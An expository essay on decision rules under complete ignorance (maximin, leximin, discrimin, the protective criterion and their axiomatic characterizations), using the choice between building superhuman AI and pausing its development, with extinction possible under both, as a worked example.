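# Leximin and tie-breaking when every option's worst case is catastrophic

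## Why maximin cannot choose between two options that both risk extinction

Maximin is a rule for choosing when the chooser does not know how things will turn out. The chooser finds the worst outcome each option could lead to, then takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) lists uses of the rule in two-player game theory (where it goes back to John von Neumann's work of 1928), in statistics, in deciding where to put warehouses, and in welfare economics that follows the philosopher John Rawls in trying to make the worst-off member of society as well off as possible.

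Maximin appeals most when a bad outcome would be irreversible, and human extinction is the clearest example. Some arguments for halting the development of superhuman AI resemble maximin reasoning. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) describes opponents of that development who would refuse even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. Maximin supports this refusal only if a halt could not also end in extinction. If it could, the worst outcomes of the two options are equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, handles such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on until it reaches a difference.

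### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of options, states and outcomes. The options are the things the chooser can do. A state is one complete way the world might be, on which the result of each option depends. Exactly one state is actual, but the chooser does not know which. An outcome is what happens if the chooser takes a given option in a given state. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Eric Maskin (1979) treats an option as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2019) presents the same information as a payoff matrix, with a row for each option, a column for each state, and a number in each cell that is higher for more desirable outcomes.

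Under complete ignorance, the chooser has only this matrix. They know which states are possible but have no probabilities for them, and cannot even say that one state is more likely than another. They know much less than someone facing ordinary uncertainty, who may be unable to predict the weather but still has some idea of the odds. Many people assign probabilities to an AI catastrophe, but under the assumption of complete ignorance, nobody is justified in doing so.

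Write u(a, s) for the value of the outcome that option a has in state s. With a finite list of states, option a is a maximin choice if

min_s u(a, s) ≥ min_s u(b, s) for every available option b,

where min_s stands for the lowest value across all the states. Denœux illustrates the rule with an investor who must pick one of several stocks and can foresee three economic scenarios:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst payoff |
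|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Stock 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Stock 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 |

Maximin compares only the lowest payoffs, so an investor who follows it buys stock 1, whose lowest payoff is one point higher than stock 4's. The investor does this even though stock 4 pays three times as much in scenario 2 and slightly more in scenario 3.

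### Building and pausing in four states

Now suppose the options are building, which means developing superhuman AI on the current course, and pausing, which means halting that development for a long or indefinite time. Two things are unknown: whether alignment, the problem of getting such an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard or easy, and whether a hazard unrelated to AI will arise that would kill everyone unless something averts it. Together they give four possible states.

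If alignment is hard, building ends in extinction (E), whether or not the hazard comes. If alignment is easy, building ends in flourishing (F), because the aligned AI averts any hazard. Pausing ends in extinction if the hazard comes and in stagnation (S) if it does not, however hard alignment is. In stagnation, people survive but without the benefits a well-aligned AI could have brought. Let E = 0, S = 1 and F = 2.

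| | Hard, hazard | Hard, no hazard | Easy, hazard | Easy, no hazard | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pausing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers show only the order of the outcomes. Flourishing could be assigned 2 or two million without changing how maximin ranks the options.

Both rows have a minimum of 0, so maximin ranks building and pausing as equally good. Yet the options differ in three of the four states. Building is better in both states where alignment is easy, and pausing is better where alignment is hard and no hazard comes. A thoughtful person might find it difficult to choose between the two options, but is unlikely to be indifferent.

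### How far the tie extends

If extinction is the worst possible outcome, any option that ends in extinction in at least one state has a minimum of 0. All such options therefore tie under maximin, however many extinction states they have and however good their other outcomes are. An option that ended in extinction in one state out of a million would tie with building and with pausing.

A third option, deliberately destroying humanity, would have outcomes (0, 0, 0, 0) in the table. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Pausing and building both dominate destruction, since each does at least as well in every state and better in two. Maximin still ranks all three options equally because each has a worst outcome of 0.

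If there are finitely many states, an option that is worse than some rival in every state cannot be a maximin choice. In the state where the rival does worst, that option does even worse, so its minimum is lower. A dominated option can therefore tie with its rival only if it matches the rival in at least one state and does worse in others, as the destruction of humanity does here. With infinitely many states, an option can tie with a rival that is better in every state. In an example from Mosquera and colleagues, the options a and the states s are whole numbers, and the payoff is arctan(a − s). Raising a by one improves the payoff in every state, but as s grows, every option's payoff approaches −π/2, so all the options tie.

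Mosquera and colleagues do not consider it a flaw that maximin cannot choose between two options that both risk extinction. They distinguish choosing rationally, which means looking for the best option, from choosing cautiously, which means trying to avoid disaster, and point out that two options can share a worst case even when one is plainly better. This seems a fair account of what caution means. But it is little help to someone who has to act when every available option could end in the same disaster, because caution in this sense then permits every option, including deliberately destroying humanity.

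An obvious fix is to remove dominated options before applying maximin. Denœux presents decision under ignorance in this order, beginning with the principle that one should never choose a dominated act. This fix rules out the destructive option, but it doesn't help with the original choice between building and pausing, because each does better than the other in some state and so neither is dominated.

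Options can tie under maximin even if some of them carry no extinction risk of their own. If shelters made pausing survivable whatever happened, its row would become (1, 1, 1, 1), and maximin would favour it over building, 1 against 0. But Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, observes that nobody can eliminate extinction risk completely, and gives the example of a vacuum phase transition that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. If that possibility is added as a fifth column, every possible option has a 0 in it, so the minimum of pausing falls back to 0 and all the options tie, even though no choice makes any difference in the new state. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, call it a central objection to maximin that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low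 these are.

Bostrom drew a different conclusion from the same observation. He argued that, under maximin, people should choose whatever brings the greatest benefit on the assumption that extinction is coming, and so should all start partying. This is compatible with the tie, because the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Maximin selects nothing if extinction is a single outcome, but if extinction after a pleasant decade is better than extinction after a grim one, it selects the option with the pleasanter last decade. Neither result would help anyone decide whether to build superhuman AI.

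### What the example assumes

Building and pausing tie under maximin only if extinction is the worst outcome, but a future of vast and permanent suffering might well be worse than a future with nobody in it. If only building could lead to such a future, maximin would choose pausing, and if only pausing could, it would choose building. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The size of these differences is irrelevant to maximin, which needs only the ranking, with the death of everyone at the bottom.

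The example also treats extinction as equally bad whatever causes it. Bostrom allows that some extinction scenarios may be relatively benign on some theories of value. One might think extinction is less bad if AI systems outlive humanity and have worthwhile lives, or if it comes later, because more people will have lived. Anyone who ranks extinctions this way breaks the tie, but must then let that ranking alone decide between the options, however small the difference.

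The assumption most specific to this case is that pausing can end in extinction. Bostrom accepts this in his 2026 paper, where he describes the choice as one between different risky trajectories and says that dangers from technologies other than AI are likely to grow. He also expects deaths from disease and ageing if nobody builds superintelligence, but those deaths, however many, are not extinction, so they do not put a 0 in the table.

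Natural disasters only weakly support the assumption. Humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom judges the chance that one causes extinction within a century to be extremely small. A hazard that people make, such as an engineered virus, is a better example. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction, more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war above badly programmed superintelligence. He was unsure whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, but included it because nobody could be sure it would not. That is the right test under complete ignorance, where a state belongs in the table if it is possible, however improbable it seems.

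Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would reject the way the example frames the choice. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy, because he thinks the real alternatives are to rush ahead and kill everyone or to take the time to do the job properly. He objects to equating a pause with permanent stagnation, and comes close to denying that pausing is dangerous at all. But his argument is about people who are dying of age and disease, and what medicine could do for them without superintelligence. It doesn't address the possibility of a lethal pandemic or a nuclear war during the pause. To deny the assumption that pausing also risks extinction, one would have to hold that humanity could not possibly pause and still die out.

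*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, says that the destruction of humanity is by far the most likely result of rushing to build AI, but that it is not completely certain. Even on this view, the states in which alignment is easy therefore remain in the table, though they would be very improbable.

The further assumption that a successful AI averts the hazard does not affect the tie. In a talk on why experts disagree about the danger of superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) argues that the danger lies in the power it would confer and in its making dangerous technologies easier to develop, even if no AI ever went out of control. If he is right, building might end in extinction in the state where alignment is easy and the hazard comes. The row for building would then be (0, 0, 0, 2), and its minimum would still be 0.

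### What a tie-breaker has to do

A rule that repairs maximin must first rank either building or pausing above the other, and it should do so using the differences that maximin ignores.

The tie-breaking rule must also respect dominance. Maskin separates two dominance conditions. Strict dominance rules out an option that is worse than a rival in every state, and maximin satisfies it when there are finitely many states. Admissibility also rules out an option that is worse than a rival in some states and better in none. Maximin violates this condition, as the tie with the destruction of humanity showed. Tossing a coin among the tied options would produce a choice but would also violate admissibility, because the coin might select the destructive option.

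Finally, the choice should not depend on arbitrary details of how someone describes the problem, such as the order of the columns or, arguably, their number. Denœux illustrates the problem with an investor who chooses the stock with the highest average payoff across the scenarios, which is stock 4, at 41. Splitting scenario 1 into two states, one with life on Mars and one without, makes its payoffs count twice. The average of stock 4 then drops to 36.25, and stock 2 takes the lead with 42.5. Maskin considers immunity to this kind of splitting closer to the idea of complete ignorance than any other condition he examines. Whoever draws up the table for building and pausing has the same freedom to split states, since "a lethal hazard comes" could be one state or one state for each kind of hazard.

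## How leximin breaks the tie, and how it differs from similar rules

Leximin first compares the options' worst outcomes, as maximin does, and continues if they tie. For each option, the chooser lists the outcomes from worst to best, with one entry for every state, and compares the lists place by place from the worst end. The option with the better outcome at the first place where the lists differ ranks higher. If the lists never differ, the options are equally good.

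With n states, write a₍₁₎ ≤ a₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ a₍ₙ₎ for the values of option a in ascending order, whichever states they come from. Leximin ranks a above b if there is a place k such that

a₍ₖ₎ > b₍ₖ₎, and a₍ᵢ₎ = b₍ᵢ₎ for every i < k.

Maximin looks only at the first place. Leximin therefore agrees with maximin whenever maximin ranks one option above another, and can differ from it only in a tie. Sorting the two rows of the four-state example gives:

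| | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pausing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lists first differ at the third place, where building has flourishing and pausing has stagnation, so leximin selects building. It would do so no matter how small the gap between flourishing and stagnation.

"Second-worst" here means the outcome in the second-worst state, though in everyday speech it might mean the next kind of outcome above extinction. Each option has two extinction states, which count separately and fill the first two places.

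*Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) uses an equivalent definition based on counting. We count the states in which each option does better than a threshold, and raise the threshold until the counts differ. Building and pausing each do better than extinction in two states. Building does better than stagnation in two states and pausing in none, so building wins. When extinction is the worst outcome, leximin therefore favors the option with the fewest extinction states, and compares how good survival would be only if those numbers are equal. Building is no safer than pausing by this count, so it wins here because of its benefits.

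### From people to states

Leximin began as a rule about fairness. Rawls's difference principle ranks social arrangements by how well the worst-off people fare. Like maximin, it ranks two arrangements equally if the worst-off fare equally well in both, even if everybody else is better off in one of them. The economist Amartya Sen fixed this in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) with a lexical version of the principle, which breaks ties between the worst-off positions by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. It is called "lexical" because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only if the first letters are the same.

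In an example from Fortemps and Pirlot, a manager must give five workers one task each, and every worker has rated every task from 0 to 1. One assignment yields ratings of (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7) for workers one to five, and another yields (0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6). The first worker rates no task above 0.4, so both assignments have a minimum of 0.4 and maximin ties them. In ascending order, the second assignment becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8), and leximin selects it because its fifth value is 0.8 rather than 0.7. The third worker is better off under the second assignment and the fifth is worse off, but leximin ignores which worker gave which rating.

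Maskin carried the rule over to choice under ignorance by treating each state as if it were a person. An option's value in a state takes the place of a person's wellbeing under a social arrangement, and the requirement to treat all people alike becomes a requirement to treat all states alike. This let him turn a theorem about social choice into one about choice under ignorance.

Leximin works the same way mathematically when it ranks states instead of people, but the justification doesn't carry over. All five workers exist, and each has to do the task the manager assigns, whereas only one state is actual, so three of the four entries in building's row describe things that will never happen. Concern for the second worst-off worker is therefore concern for a real person, while concern for the second-worst state has to rest on caution. It is less obvious that a cautious person should care about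 that state once the worst states are equally bad. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the criterion of fairness and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and sets out to defend the first without relying on the second. Anyone who wants to apply leximin to extinction therefore needs a separate argument for doing so.

To apply leximin to people, someone has to judge whether one worker's 0.5 is really better than another's 0.4. This is easier when the positions are states, because a single chooser ranks all the outcomes and doesn't need to compare different people's wellbeing beyond whatever went into that ranking.

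Treating states alike is harder to defend than treating people alike. It is a claim about what the chooser knows, rather than a widely accepted moral claim. In the example, building leads to extinction if alignment is hard and no hazard comes, and pausing leads to extinction if alignment is easy and the hazard comes. Leximin lets these two extinctions cancel out, although they happen in different states. In *Protective behaviour in games*, Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996) discuss a rule they call prudent, which counts states in the same way, and say that it assumes all the possibilities are equally likely. A defender of leximin can reply that the chooser just has no reason to treat the states differently. But the number of states, unlike the number of people, depends partly on whoever draws up the table.

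### Counting each outcome only once

Sometimes the chooser cannot list the states at all. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) reserves the term "complete ignorance" for this situation, where the chooser knows only the set of outcomes each action could have. The chooser then cannot count how many states lead to extinction.

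Set-based leximin suits such a case because it lists each distinct outcome once. Building has the set {E, F} (extinction and flourishing), and pausing has {E, S} (extinction and stagnation). The worst outcomes tie, but flourishing is better than stagnation, so building wins again, at the second place. If one list ends before the rule finds a difference, the natural convention is that the longer list wins, because its remaining outcomes are better than all those already compared. Both options therefore beat the deliberate destruction of humanity, whose set is {E}.

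People who speak loosely of comparing "second-worst outcomes" may well mean this variant. It agrees with leximin here only because building and pausing lead to extinction in equally many states. Suppose instead that there were a million states. One option leads to extinction in one state and stagnation in the rest, while another leads to flourishing in one state and extinction in the rest. Leximin would select the first option, and set-based leximin would select the second.

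Some cases of dominance also can't be seen from the sets alone. Ben Larbi and colleagues give an example with four outcomes, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. One action leads to A in one state and C in the other, while its rival leads to B and D respectively. The first action is better in both states, but this can't be determined from the sets {A, C} and {B, D}. Similarly, a pause that led to stagnation instead of extinction in one of its two extinction states would still have the set {E, S}. Set-based leximin would rank it no higher than the original pause, so that rule violates admissibility, as maximin does.

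### Breaking ties by the best outcome

A simpler way to break the tie is to compare worst outcomes and, if they are equally bad, compare best outcomes. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, calls this rule MINthenMAX. Ben Larbi and colleagues had already described it under the name Minmax. The best outcome of building is flourishing and the best outcome of pausing is stagnation, so MINthenMAX also selects building.

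Nehama developed MINthenMAX for games in which the players know nothing about one another's preferences. In one of his examples, two people want to meet on a street with four possible meeting places. One of them knows that the other will go to an end of the street, but not which end. Wherever this person goes, the two might miss each other, so maximin ranks all four places equally, including the two in the middle, where a meeting is impossible. MINthenMAX rules out the middle places because even the best outcome there is a missed meeting. Leximin would rule them out too. Nehama considers breaking ties by the second-worst outcome but rejects the idea because splitting a state in two can change the result.

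Whatever its merits in games, MINthenMAX is a strange rule for choices about extinction. If no option can remove the risk entirely, as Bostrom argued, the choice always depends on the best outcome, and a rule that began as a form of caution becomes purely optimistic.

When shelters make a pause survivable, as in the earlier case, and the fifth state is an unavoidable vacuum phase transition, the row for pausing is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the row for building is (0, 0, 2, 2, 0). MINthenMAX and set-based leximin both select building, even though only building leads to extinction in any state besides the unavoidable one. Leximin sorts each row from worst to best, giving (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) for pausing and (0, 0, 0, 2, 2) for building, and selects pausing because it is better at the second place. Anyone drawn to maximin by a wish to avoid disaster has good reason to prefer leximin here.

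### Ignoring the states in which the options agree

Another rule, discrimin, drops every state in which the two options have equally good outcomes, including the fifth, and applies maximin to the rest. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997) found ranking by the minimum alone too crude, and they discuss discrimin together with leximin in *Beyond Min Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision*. Without the vacuum state, the worst outcome of pausing with shelters is stagnation and the worst outcome of building is extinction, so discrimin selects pausing.

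In the original example, building and pausing have the same outcome only when alignment is hard and the hazard comes. Discrimin ignores that state, which leaves (0, 2, 2) for building and (1, 0, 1) for pausing. The lowest value in each list is still 0, so the options remain tied.

*Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion* (Barberà and Jackson, 1988) compares the protective criterion with maximin and leximin. The protective criterion is usually described as comparing the sets of states in which each option leads to the worst outcome. If one option's set lies inside the other's and is smaller, that option wins. If the sets are identical, the criterion makes the same comparison for the next-worst outcome, and so on. If neither set contains the other, it gives no verdict.

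For building and pausing, the sets of extinction states are:

- building: hard with hazard, hard without hazard;
- pausing: hard with hazard, easy with hazard.

Each set contains a state that the other lacks, and the protective criterion never weighs one state against another, so it gives no verdict. Leximin would count two states in each set and move on to the better outcomes. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues point out that the protective criterion, unlike the rule that counts states, does not assume that states are equally likely. This arguably makes it more faithful to complete ignorance than leximin, but it gives no guidance here to someone who must choose.

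Discrimin and the protective criterion always produce the same strict preferences. Fortemps and Pirlot report that Barberà and Jackson arrived at the rule in welfare economics and Brewka independently in logic. They also prove that it coincides with a rule Behringer proposed in *On optimal decisions under complete ignorance* (1977).

Behringer's version rests on regret, which helps to explain why the rule reaches no decision here. If we again think of each state as a person, choosing a over b is acceptable when somebody gains by it and everyone who loses still ends up better off than that gainer would have been under b. Neither building nor pausing meets this condition. If humanity builds, the person in the state "hard, no hazard" gets extinction instead of stagnation, and nobody would have fared worse than extinction under pausing. If humanity pauses, the person in the state "easy, hazard"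 gets extinction instead of flourishing, and nobody would have fared worse than extinction under building.

Fortemps and Pirlot call the undecided cases indifference, but warn that this indifference is not transitive. A more prosperous pause shows why. In it, people still die out if the hazard comes, but live somewhat better than in ordinary stagnation if it does not. This pause dominates the original one, so it must rank higher. Yet the rule ranks neither pause above or below building, because both pauses lead to extinction in the same states. If building were exactly as good as each pause, the two pauses would have to be equally good, which they are not. So it is clearer to say that the rule fails to compare building with pausing.

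### When the rules disagree

The protective criterion does rank one option above another if one option's extinction states include all of the other's and more. Suppose, as Nielsen's argument allows, that the hazard kills everyone even if humanity builds an aligned AI, and the row for building becomes (0, 0, 0, 2). Building's extinction states now include both of pausing's, plus the state where alignment is hard and no hazard comes, so the protective criterion selects pausing. Leximin also selects pausing, since it always agrees with the protective criterion when that criterion ranks one option above another. MINthenMAX and set-based leximin still select building, because humanity flourishes in one of its states.

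Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues prove that the protective criterion and the counting of states lead to the same choices in finite games where players may randomize between their strategies and judge the result by its average payoff. In the original example, a fair coin toss between building and pausing would have average values of (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5). Only one state now has the value 0, and both building and pausing lead to extinction in that state, so both rules rank the coin toss above either option.

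It would be odd to settle the matter by tossing a coin. The toss is an improvement only if a half chance of extinction counts as a better outcome than certain extinction, and only if the outcomes are given numerical values, though the example only ranked them. Once the coin has landed, humanity builds or pauses with the same prospects as before. If how the coin lands is instead counted as part of the state, the toss leads to extinction in half of the states, just as building and pausing do.

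Without the coin toss, the rules rank building and pausing as follows. The last column gives the results if the hazard kills everyone even when alignment is easy and humanity builds.

| Rule | What it compares if the worst outcomes are equally bad | Original example | Hazard kills despite aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Nothing further | Tie | Tie |
| Leximin | Second-worst outcome, then third-worst, counting every state | Building | Pausing |
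| Set-based leximin | Next-worst distinct outcome, counting each once | Building | Building |
| MINthenMAX | Best outcome | Building | Building |
| Discrimin | Worst outcome among the states where the options differ | Tie | Pausing |
| Protective criterion | Which states lead to the worst outcomes, by inclusion | No verdict | Pausing |

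## The axioms that single out maximin and leximin

Examples show where these rules disagree, but not which one to follow. Decision theorists therefore also compare rules by axioms, which are general conditions that one might want any rule to meet. A characterization theorem proves that only one rule, or one family of rules, meets every axiom on a given list. Anyone who adopts that rule must accept all the axioms on the list, so a person who objects to one of them has to reject the rule, and rejecting the rule always means rejecting at least one axiom.

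### What the axioms require

Write (2, 0, 1) for an option worth 2 in the first state, 0 in the second and 1 in the third.

Ordering requires a rule to rank all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and the ranking of any two options cannot depend on which others are available. The ranking must also be consistent, so if (2, 0) ranks at least as high as (1, 1), and (1, 1) at least as high as (0, 1), then (2, 0) ranks at least as high as (0, 1). Maskin derives this ranking from two conditions on choice. First, an option chosen from a menu must still be chosen when other options are removed. Second, if two options tie for first place, then after options are added to the menu, either both are still in first place or neither is.

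Dominance comes in three strengths. Under weak dominance, an option at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high, so (1, 1) ranks no lower than (1, 0). Under strict dominance, an option that is better in every state ranks higher, so (2, 1) beats (1, 0). Under admissibility, an option ranks higher if it is better in at least one state and worse in none, and only this condition requires (1, 1) to beat (1, 0).

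Symmetry requires that relabelling the states leave the ranking of options unchanged. Given ordering, this means (0, 1) and (1, 0) must tie. If a rule ranked (0, 1) higher, swapping the labels of the two states would force it to rank (1, 0) higher as well.

Deletion of repetitious states and separability are easy to confuse because both concern states that seem to add nothing. Deletion applies when two states are copies of each other. It requires (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) to compare in the same way as (2, 0) and (1, 1), because each option has the same outcome in the last two states. Separability applies when both options have the same outcome in some state. It requires (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) to compare in the same way as (0, 2, 5) and (1, 1, 5), because the options in each pair differ only in the first two states.

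### Why only the best and worst outcomes matter

The oldest of these theorems goes back to notes that Leonid Hurwicz wrote in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), his first version was inelegant, and Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped tidy it up. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, first printed in 1972, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) wanted to describe a chooser who has no information that distinguishes one state from another, without assuming a fixed list of states.

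In their theorem, as Maskin restates it, a rule satisfies ordering, weak dominance, symmetry and deletion exactly when it depends only on each option's best and worst outcomes and never ranks an option lower because either of those outcomes is better. Maximin, MINthenMAX and the Hurwicz criterion are all such rules. The Hurwicz criterion scores an option as α times its best value plus (1 − α) times its worst, for some fixed α between 0 and 1.

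The proof is short for three states. Let m be the worst outcome and M the best.

1. (m, m, M) ties with (M, M, m). The first two states are copies, so deletion reduces the comparison to (m, M) against (M, m), which tie by symmetry.
2. (M, M, m) ties with (m, M, M) by symmetry, since the two differ only in the order of the states.
3. So (m, m, M) ties with (m, M, M).
4. By weak dominance, (m, x, M) ranks between these two for any middle outcome x. They tie, so the middle outcome makes no difference.

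If there are a million states, a rule of this kind cannot distinguish an option that leads to extinction in one of them and flourishing in the rest from an option that leads to flourishing in one and extinction in the rest.

The theorem also implies that set-based leximin violates weak dominance, because that rule satisfies ordering, symmetry and deletion but depends on outcomes between the extremes. Suppose building led to stagnation instead of extinction in one of its two extinction states. Its set of outcomes would grow from {extinction, flourishing} to {extinction, stagnation, flourishing}, and its second-worst distinct outcome would fall from flourishing to stagnation. Set-based leximin would therefore rank building lower, even though the change made it safer.

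### The conflict between admissibility and deletion

The options (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have the same worst and best outcomes. The axioms of Arrow and Hurwicz make them tie, but admissibility ranks (0, 1, 1) higher. If 0 is extinction and 1 is survival, humanity survives in one state under the first option and in two under the second.

Giving up weak dominance would not remove the conflict. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, derives it from ordering, symmetry, deletion and admissibility alone. With the values changed to 0 and 1, the proof uses three options:

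| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

States 1 and 2 are copies when only options a and b are compared, so deletion reduces the options to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which tie. Options b and c also tie, because swapping states 1 and 3 turns one into the other. Ordering then requires options a and c to tie. But option c is at least as good as option a in every state and better in state 2, so admissibility ranks c higher. Therefore, no rule can satisfy all four axioms.

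Every rule for complete ignorance must violate at least one of the axioms. As Gustafsson notes, maximin and the Hurwicz criterion violate admissibility, leximin violates deletion, and the protective criterion violates transitivity. The protective criterion ranks c above a but ranks b equal to both.

Gustafsson uses the proof to defend the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all states as equally probable. Critics such as Ken Binmore consider it fatal that splitting a state in two can change the principle's verdict. Gustafsson replies that this objection would also rule out every plausible rival. This reply also helps leximin, but only against opponents who accept admissibility and ordering. A defender of maximin can accept the proof and reject admissibility, and a defender of the protective criterion can reject ordering.

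### Milnor's route to maximin

The axioms of Arrow and Hurwicz leave open how to weigh the best outcome against the worst. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studies the axioms behind several rules for choosing against an indifferent "nature". One of its theorems, which Maskin restates, settles this by showing that maximin is the only rule satisfying ordering, symmetry, deletion, strict dominance, convexity and continuity.

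Convexity requires that if two options tie for first place, an option with values halfway between theirs is at least as good. If (0, 4) and (4, 0) tie, then (2, 2) must rank at least as high as either. Continuity requires that a preference that holds for every option in a converging sequence also holds for the limit. If (1 + 1/k, 1 + 1/k) ranks at least as high as (0, 3) for every positive whole number k, then so does (1, 1).

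Strict dominance and continuity together imply weak dominance, so only the best and worst outcomes matter. By symmetry, (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) tie. Their midpoint, (0, 4, 4), ranks at least as high by convexity. But (0, 4, 4) has the same best and worst outcomes as (0, 0, 4), so lowering the best outcome from 8 to 4 doesn't make the option worse. Repeating the argument shows the same for lowering it to 2, then to 1, and so on towards 0. By continuity, (0, 0, 8) then ties with (0, 0, 0). If 0 stands for extinction, any option that might end in extinction is therefore no better than one that certainly will.

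Maskin also considers dropping continuity and adding weak dominance back as a separate axiom. The rule must still select from the maximin choices, but it may break some of their ties. The halving argument shows that all best outcomes above 0 count the same, so the rule can only break ties between options that might end in extinction and options that are certain to. It could reject the deliberate destruction of humanity, but building and pausing would still tie.

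Replacing convexity with linearity in Milnor's list gives the Hurwicz criterion, with α unspecified. Linearity requires the ranking to stay the same if we multiply every value by the same positive number or add the same number to all of them. For instance, doubling the values of (0, 3) and (1, 1) must not change which ranks higher. The Hurwicz criterion scores (0, 0, 8) at 8α and (0, 4, 4) at 4α, so convexity holds only if α is 0.

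Maximin can violate strict dominance when there are infinitely many states, so Mosquera and colleagues characterize it for such cases with a different axiom. The axiom allows a rule to select a dominated option only if the rule also selects every option that dominates it. Mosquera and colleagues also need three more axioms for cases where a best option may not exist.

### Maskin's route to leximin

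To single out leximin, Maskin instead resolves the conflict between admissibility and deletion by giving up deletion. The theorem assumes ordering, admissibility, symmetry, separability and two new axioms.

Under the first of these, ordinality, only the order of the outcomes matters. If (1, 2) beats (0, 3), it must also beat (0, 1000), since 1000 takes the same place in the order as 3. Ordinality implies linearity, because multiplying all the outcomes by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change their order.

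The other axiom, weak pessimism, requires that the chooser sometimes pass up an option with a better best outcome. Choosing (1, 1) over (0, 2) once is enough to satisfy it.

If there are infinitely many levels of outcome, leximin is the only rule that satisfies all six axioms. Without weak pessimism, the only other possibility is leximax, which compares the best outcomes first, then the second-best, and so on.

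The proof rests on a social choice theorem that Maskin carries over from people to states. The theorem comes from *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), in which d'Aspremont and Gevers imagine a planner who ranks social arrangements by how well each person fares. Admissibility becomes the principle that an arrangement is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Symmetry becomes the requirement that the ranking should not depend on who is who, and separability the requirement that it should not depend on anyone who fares equally well under every arrangement. Ordinality means that the planner can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much.

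The core of the proof is a comparison between two options that conflict in two states, such as (1, 2) and (0, 3). The narrower option, (1, 2), is better in the bad state and worse in the good one. By ordinality, the verdict must be the same for any four values in the same order. By separability, it stays the same if we add states in which the options agree, and by symmetry, it is the same whichever two states the options differ in. So the rule must settle all such conflicts the same way.

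The rule cannot rank two options as tied when one's range lies strictly inside the other's. If (1, 2) tied with (0, 3), then (½, 2) would also tie with (0, 3), because 0, ½, 2 and 3 are in the same order as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Then (1, 2) would tie with (½, 2), which violates admissibility. So the rule must either always prefer the narrower option or always prefer the wider one.

d'Aspremont and Gevers call the principle that the narrower option always wins "extremist equity". It is slightly stronger than an axiom of the economist Peter Hammond, known as Hammond equity, which says only that the narrower option is at least as good. They credit Hammond with the argument that leads from here to leximin. To see how it works, compare (2, 2, 2) with (1, 9, 9), which leximin ranks lower. Two applications of extremist equity and one of admissibility give the same result:

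(1, 9, 9) < (1.2, 1.9, 9) < (1.5, 1.9, 1.9) < (2, 2, 2).

The first step raises state 1 by 0.2 and lowers state 2 by 7.1. The second raises state 1 by 0.3 and lowers state 3 by 7.1. The last step improves every state. With a million nines the chain would have a million steps, but it would still end at an option that (2, 2, …, 2) dominates. A small gain in the worst state where the options differ therefore outweighs losses of any size in any number of better states. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to dictatorship by a rank, because the worst-off position whose occupant is not indifferent always decides.

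If the wider option always ranked higher, the same reasoning would lead to leximax. Leximax always ranks the option with the better best outcome higher, so weak pessimism excludes it.

### How many levels of outcome the theorem needs

The chain above relies on values between 1 and 2. If extinction, stagnation and flourishing were the only conceivable outcomes, no outcome would fall between extinction and stagnation, and the theorem would fail.

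Suppose a rule assigns 0 to extinction, 0.6 to stagnation and 1 to flourishing, and ranks options by the sum of these values across states. It satisfies ordering, admissibility, symmetry and separability. It also satisfies ordinality, because with only three possible outcomes, the only relabeling that preserves their order leaves each one unchanged. And it satisfies weak pessimism, since it prefers stagnation in two states (1.2) to extinction in one and flourishing in the other (1). But it prefers extinction in one state and flourishing in two (2) to stagnation in all three (1.8), while leximin ranks them the other way.

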